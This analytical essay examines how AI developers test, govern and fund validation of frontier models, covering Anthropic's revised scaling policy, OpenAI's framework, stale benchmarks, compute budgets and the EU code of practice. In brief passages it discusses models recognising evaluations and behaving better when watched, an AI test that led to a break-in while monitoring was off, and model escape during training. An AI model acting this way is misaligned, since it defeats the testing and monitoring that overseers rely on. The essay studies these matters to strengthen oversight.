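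The company also changed a threshold in its virus trial. It had treated an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important warning sign, but lowered the figure to 1.8 after further analysis and expert advice, so a model now has to be more helpful to trigger the warning. This made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose average of 6.6 was above both figures. The change would decide the result for a model that averaged three, and readers would want to know whether the company made it before or after seeing the score.

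### Who may change the rules

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy nineteen days after releasing Opus 4.6. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such protections.

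Anthropic now promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

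Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the revision. First, its preset levels were ambiguous, because models came close to them and no test could settle whether they had crossed. In biology, for example, the models passed most quick tests, but neither these results nor a long laboratory trial settled the question, and more powerful models arrive before such trials finish. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

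Many outsiders saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reported that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and that many expected Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would interfere much with its business.

Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly. But developers and the public want commitments mainly for the moment when keeping them becomes expensive. In February, Anthropic thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the entry-level researcher threshold. The version in force since July has no such threshold. Its threshold for automated research requires models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress to double in speed. (A separate section covers sabotage by AI systems that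 a company relies on heavily, and it applies at a lower level of ability.)

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. These two executives also decide on releases, so the board's approval is the main safeguard. Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

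Anthropic made four revisions between February and July, two of which changed the threshold for automated research. Under the July revision, AI could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if progress from other sources slowed enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic chose this definition because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. The definition is reasonable, but Anthropic settled it while its models were taking over more and more of its research.

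A better procedure would let a company apply a stricter rule at once, but apply a looser one only to models whose testing begins at least 60 days after the rule is published. Managers could still correct a bad threshold, but they couldn't loosen one to pass a model already being tested.

At OpenAI, the people who decide on releases have even more control over the rules. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without the group's involvement. The board can reverse leadership's decision.

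In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level. OpenAI therefore had to work out much of its response while a valuable model was waiting.

### Rivals and the argument from competition

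The same 2025 framework lets OpenAI require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports objections from several critics. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competition governs the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the openness of such frameworks but worried that companies might downgrade a risk just as their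 models approached it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but complained that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

How much the clause permits depends mostly on the condition about overall risk. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a reckless rival's stop 50%, the requirement to stay ahead of the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 51%. The condition about overall risk would rule that out unless nearly all the attackers could use the rival's model instead. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, at a time when it is losing customers to the rival.

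Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on a wider argument that one company can't hold a strict rule alone, because the danger to the public depends on every developer. A company that stops to build better protections loses time and money to less careful rivals, who then release the same dangerous models slightly later. The careful company may also lose the money and staff it needs for safety research, and much of its influence over governments and other developers. If so, keeping the rule could make everyone less safe.

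The argument is fairly convincing for misuse. If five companies offer models that could help a terrorist and one withdraws, he can use any of the other four. The argument is weaker for accidents inside a company. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance a year of letting a model escape during training and cause a disaster. The combined chance is about 4.9%, and if one developer eliminates its own risk, that falls to about 3.9% even if the others change nothing. OpenAI could have kept its monitoring on during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in without any rival agreeing to do the same.

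The claim about lost influence is also hard to test. It would justify almost any release by a company that believes the world is safer with it in the lead, and every developer can believe that. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra suggests that a leading company can withstand a delay of weeks, but it is weak evidence about a delay of two years.

Competition from a rival may affect what a company should do about a test result, but it gives no reason to run fewer tests, move a threshold or report a lower score. A company that releases a model because of a rival can still record that the model reached the threshold and that the directors accepted the risk. Anthropic's current policy partly requires this kind of openness. If comparisons with rivals are a major factor in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve it, and the company must acknowledge when it thinks its models pose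 a significant risk in absolute terms.

Companies could also make their strict rules conditional on each other. If each of three developers promises to pause at a threshold as long as the other two do, none gives up its competitive position by promising. But each must be able to check that the others are complying, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its own conditional promises apply. Outside evaluators who work at several companies could supply some of that information. Shared tests and thresholds would also help, since a promise to match a rival means little if the two companies measure different things.

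There has been some movement in this direction. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

### When tests go stale

Technical staff are more likely to object that a fixed test stops working. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of the hacking challenges in Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress with its existing hacking tests. Requiring a test that every new model passes wastes time and computing power, and so does requiring one that every new model fails if its threshold no longer matches the danger.

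Models may also come to recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use. A fixed set of scenarios makes recognition more likely because descriptions and examples of the scenarios get into training data. Anthropic investigated this in Opus 4.6 by repeating some behavioural tests while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. A protocol could require such a check, and could discount any test in which more than, say, a tenth of transcripts show that the model suspected it was being tested. The suppression check is useful because transcripts miss any suspicions the model doesn't write down.

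Both problems are good reasons to replace the questions, but developers can do that without changing the procedure. A school examination board writes new questions every year but keeps the syllabus, the length of the paper and the marking rules. An AI developer could decide in advance where new tasks will come from, how many it will use and how it will score them. It could also run at least one older model on both the old and new tests, so that readers can tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or the questions.

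OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On the new version, Astra took control of the target program far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. OpenAI reported both the perfect score and the possible overlap with training data.

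This was a controlled replacement because the kind of task stayed the same, recent disclosure limited which flaws OpenAI could choose, and the older model provided a comparison. But OpenAI made the new test itself, after seeing a result that threatened its release date. If Astra had done poorly on the new test, outsiders would have had to trust that the new flaws were no harder to exploit than the old ones. Twenty tasks is also a small sample. A model that solved ten could have a long-run success rate from about 28% to 72%.

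OpenAI could reduce these problems by writing the replacement rule before the next model arrives. For example, the rule could require testing on every serious V8 flaw disclosed in the previous three months, with an outside evaluator confirming the list. Each test would need a new list because the 20 flaws are public and may be in the next model's training data.

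## Protected budgets for time, computing power and staff

A protocol can require 20 new hacking tasks for every model, but validators need people to write the tasks and chips to run them on. If the head of research can borrow those people and chips in a busy month, the validators will have to skip some tests and list them in the report as missing.

A protected budget is time, computing power or staff that a company reserves for validation and that the training or product side can't take back. If a company gives its validators 1,000 chips on Monday and reclaims them on Thursday, the budget was large but unprotected. No budget is completely safe, because a board can abolish any rule it made. How well a budget is protected depends on who would have to agree to a cut and who would find out about it.

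### Four forms of protection

| Form | Example | Who could take the resource back |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 2% of the company's computing power every quarter | Whoever allocates computing power, or decides what the 2% is a share of |
| Minimum testing period | 20 working days between receiving the release candidate and the release decision | The executive who sets the launch date |
| Reserve released by a trigger | 500 extra chips if a score comes within ten points of a threshold | Whoever rules on whether the trigger has occurred, or lends out the idle chips |
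| Right to stop other work | No new training environments while more than 50 await review | Whoever can order the work to restart |

Reserving a fixed share of computing power for validation is simple, and the amount grows with the company. The reserved chips needn't sit idle, because scheduling software can assign them to training until a validator submits a test. If validators instead get only what training leaves over, they get the least in the weeks before a release, when demand for chips is high.

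A minimum testing period is the easiest of these budgets for outsiders to check, because they need only two dates. But developers can use up the period by handing over an early snapshot and changing the model afterwards, so a large change should restart the period.

A reserve of computing power suits tests that most models will never need. But idle chips look like waste, and a manager may argue that a score eleven points from the threshold isn't close enough to justify using them. A company could avoid that argument by releasing the reserve whenever validators say they can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

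The right to stop other work takes no resources until somebody uses it. It also gives developers a reason to want enough reviewers, because a shortage would halt their own projects. Anthropic did something similar when it froze changes to its training environments in April 2026, as did OpenAI when it paused its largest training run that August. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure systems first, while much other work on Astra waited. But the companies made these decisions themselves, and apart from OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms, neither has announced a standing right for validators to stop other people's work.

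### From a failure rate to a budget

A company should base the size of its validation budget on what it wants to be able to claim. In an example with invented figures, a company plans to let its staff give a coding agent 2,000 tasks a day. Before it does, it wants to know about any fault that would make the agent delete the wrong files at least once a day, or in 1 of every 2,000 tasks.

| Step | Illustrative assumption | Result |
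|---|---|---|
| Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault | 3 ÷ 0.0005 | 6,000 runs |
| Repeats after software errors | A quarter extra | 7,500 runs |
| Computing power | Each run uses two chips for five hours | 75,000 chip-hours |
| Computing cost | $3 per chip-hour | $225,000 |
| Preparation | Writing and debugging the tasks | One week |
| Running the tests | 500 chips, so 250 runs at a time | 150 hours, or about a week |
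| Reading the results | A monitor flags 120 runs, and four reviewers spend two hours on each, working six hours a day | Ten working days, or two weeks |
| Total time | | Four weeks |

If the reviewers find no failures, the company can say with 95% confidence that the agent would delete the wrong files less than about once a day. A 50% budget cut weakens that claim, and how much depends on what managers cut.

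| What managers halve | Runs that count | Chance of catching a once-a-day fault | Failures a day that a clean result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 | 95% | Up to 1 |
| Chip-hours | 3,000 | 78% | Up to 2 |
| Reviewers | 3,000 | 78% | Up to 2 |
| Calendar time | 2,000 | 63% | Up to 3 |

Halving the reviewers is as harmful as halving the chip-hours because half of the warnings go unread. (The table assumes that the monitor flags every real failure.) Halving the time is worse because preparation still takes a week, which leaves one week for the runs instead of three, so the team can complete only a third of them.

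Managers are also most likely to cut the time allowed for testing. If testing delays a model that would earn $1 million a day by four weeks, the company loses $28 million, which is over a hundred times the cost of the chips. The company could save some of that money by using 1,000 chips and eight reviewers. The test would then take about two and a half weeks and use the same number of chip-hours and reviewer-hours.

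The example also shows why a fixed share of computing power is hard to set. The number of runs needed depends on how widely people will use the model, which a fixed share doesn't take into account. If customers gave the agent two million tasks a day, and the company still wanted to catch any fault that occurs once a day, it would need six million runs at a cost of $225 million. Few companies would pay that to test for one fault. The rest would have to accept a weaker claim or rely on monitoring to catch the failures that testing missed.

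### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known promise of a protected budget in AI was for research. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by company co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control future AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but the team never received it, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024). The team got far less, through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between those reviews. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people.

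Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to their claims, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

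OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could have proved a breach before 2026.

The promise also covered only computing power "secured to date", so the amount stayed fixed while the company kept growing. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented number), 5% a year would have been 5,000 chips. Once it had 400,000 chips, those 5,000 would have been 1.25% of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept to one reading of a promise that sounded like a fifth of its computing power while giving the team about a hundredth. Kahn's sources did not think it had kept to any reading, because they said the team never got anything close to 20% of even the 2023 amount.

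This was a research budget, so the shortage doesn't show that the people testing GPT-4 or GPT-4o lacked chips. But a validation budget could fail in the same way. The executives who wanted chips for other work also decided on the team's requests, and the sources said only Sutskever had enough influence to argue with them. A promise to validators would be harder to weaken if it specified a number of chip-hours per quarter on current hardware and someone outside research and product released those hours.

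### What companies set aside in 2026

OpenAI's most specific figure for safety resources in 2026 was for monitoring. It estimates that monitoring inference (running a trained model) adds roughly 20% to the computing power that inference uses, and that the increase varies substantially between kinds of work.

Constantin overstated monitoring's use of computing power by calling it "a fifth of the machine". The 20% is relative to the computing power used for monitored inference, so if a company used 30% of its chips for that inference, monitoring would take up another 6%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the 20% figure reflects OpenAI's internal research.

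The 20% is an estimate of the resources that monitoring uses, which rise and fall with the amount of training. Monitoring is also separate from validation, so the 20% isn't a validation budget, and validators can't use it for a test of their choice.

OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, so a research manager can't save money by starting such a run without it. A company could similarly wait to start a training run until the validators have reserved chips for testing its snapshots.

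In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning temporarily to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Exit criteria protect staff time better than an end date does, because a manager who wants engineers back has to help them finish. Anthropic's account doesn't include the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how strict they were.

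This wasn't a validation budget either, because the engineers were mostly making the company's systems safer rather than testing its models. The leaders who had reassigned them could also have sent them back.

Anthropic also moves resources between safety projects. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of two experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September to speed up a broader set of security improvements. It judged that this would do more for safety, and in October it reported that it had broadly achieved the postponed goals. Validators need the same flexibility. A protected budget should stop product managers from taking validators' computing power, but let validators replace a weak test with a better one.

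No leading developer appears to publish a validation budget. Anthropic came closest with a figure of 1% of computing power for elicitation, which it dropped in 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it spent 700,000 GPU hours searching for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, but this was past spending on one project. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of its governance framework for European and Californian law listed risk assessment, model reporting and incident response among the framework's contents, but did not mention a testing budget.

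### What the European code requires

The European Union has written down more of what validators should get than the companies have. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter for developers of the most advanced models, which EU law calls models "with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

| Provision | What a company that signs agrees to |
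|---|---|
| Appendix 3.4, time | Enough time to design, debug, run and analyse each evaluation. "At least 20 business days" is an example, described as appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Appendix 3.4, computing power | Adequate budgets, including for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs |
| Appendix 3.4, staff | Adequate staffing that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk, plus engineers to fix bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable |
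| Appendix 3.5 | Qualified, independent outside evaluators in addition to internal tests, with adequate access, information, time and other resources |
| Measure 7.3 | A report to the EU's AI Office that describes the access and resources evaluators received |
| Measure 8.2 | Oversight by the company's management bodies of how it allocates people, money, information and computing power |

Outside evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security. They also can't depend financially on the developer, which leaves open who should pay them. A developer may go without them if its new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It may also go without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the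 risk is acceptable.

A company can dispute the figure of 20 business days by arguing that a familiar test needs only five, and sometimes it will be right. The time needed also depends on the number of reviewers. The hypothetical test of the coding agent would take 20 working days with four reviewers and 30 with two.

The code also requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market and again when something important changes. During development, companies run lighter tests that don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. They choose the trigger points for these tests, such as a date, an amount of training or a stage of development. A company could therefore let its own staff use an unreleased model for months before anyone has 20 days to test it.

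Measure 8.2 gives validators some support but little protection, because the managers who oversee the allocation of resources can also reduce it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting this part of the code, concentrates on Measure 8.1. Under that measure, a company can show that it has divided responsibilities properly partly by having an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. Validators would be much better protected if that executive also controlled their budget, but the code doesn't require this.

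Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether companies comply. The AI Office receives the description of evaluators' resources, but the public may see only a summary of the report that leaves out sensitive commercial information.

The code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the binding law behind the code. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office began enforcing them a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand information, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. It can also fine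 a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Testing for five days instead of 20 therefore doesn't in itself break the law. But the AI Office can ask the company why five days were enough, and a poor answer could help to show that it had failed in its duties under the Act. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra ones for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

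The regulator is short of validators too. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit.

### Relabelled money and easy tests

A company can reserve resources for validation and still learn nothing from it. If it promises 2% of its computing power, it could count its monitoring, its customer satisfaction tests and the tests its engineers use to tune the model toward that share. It could give the validators its oldest chips, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Superalignment team. Or it could use all of the promised computing power on 6,000 runs of tasks that every recent model has passed.

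A company can make relabelling harder by listing in advance which tests count, but easy tests are harder to rule out. One safeguard is to run the test on a model with a known fault, perhaps one deliberately trained to delete files. If that model also passes, the test is too easy or the monitor isn't working. Another safeguard is to publish what the testing covered and what faults it could detect, along with the amount spent. A second team can check a claim such as "We would probably have seen any fault that occurs once in 2,000 tasks, across 300 kinds of task", whereas "We spent $225,000" gives readers very little information.

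The European code requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. An expert who reads the samples may well notice if the tasks were trivial, though five samples can't establish a failure rate.

None of this justifies leaving the budget unprotected, because managers can relabel an unprotected budget too, and they can also take it away.

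### When a check finds nothing

A protected budget can also preserve checks that aren't worth running. Anthropic had set itself a goal of checking that its training fits its constitution, the document describing how it wants its models to behave. It reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards and found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it no longer ran the review routinely, and that a recent repeat on a sample of training data had flagged nothing.

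An empty result can mean that the data are sound, that the existing reviews catch everything, or that the new review can't detect the remaining faults. Validators can test the last possibility by planting faults. If they hide 50 bad examples in the data and the review finds 48, then finding no other faults is evidence that few remain. If it finds only five, they should repair or replace the review. Anthropic doesn't mention such a test in its update.

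The sample size also matters, and Anthropic didn't give it. If reviewers checked 1,000 examples and found nothing new, up to about 0.3% of the data, or 3,000 in every million examples, could still contain faults that only this review would catch.

Anthropic's decision still looks reasonable, since it tried the review, compared it with its existing reviews, and later checked again. Repeating the review occasionally is worthwhile because existing reviews can get worse. In the spring, some of Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about training environments, and a second check is most useful when the first starts to fail in this way.

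Validators are also more likely to admit that a check is useless if they can use its chips and staff for a different test. They then have a reason to look for one that finds something. If the chips and staff go back to training instead, validators lose part of their budget each time they retire a test, so they have a reason to keep running bad ones.
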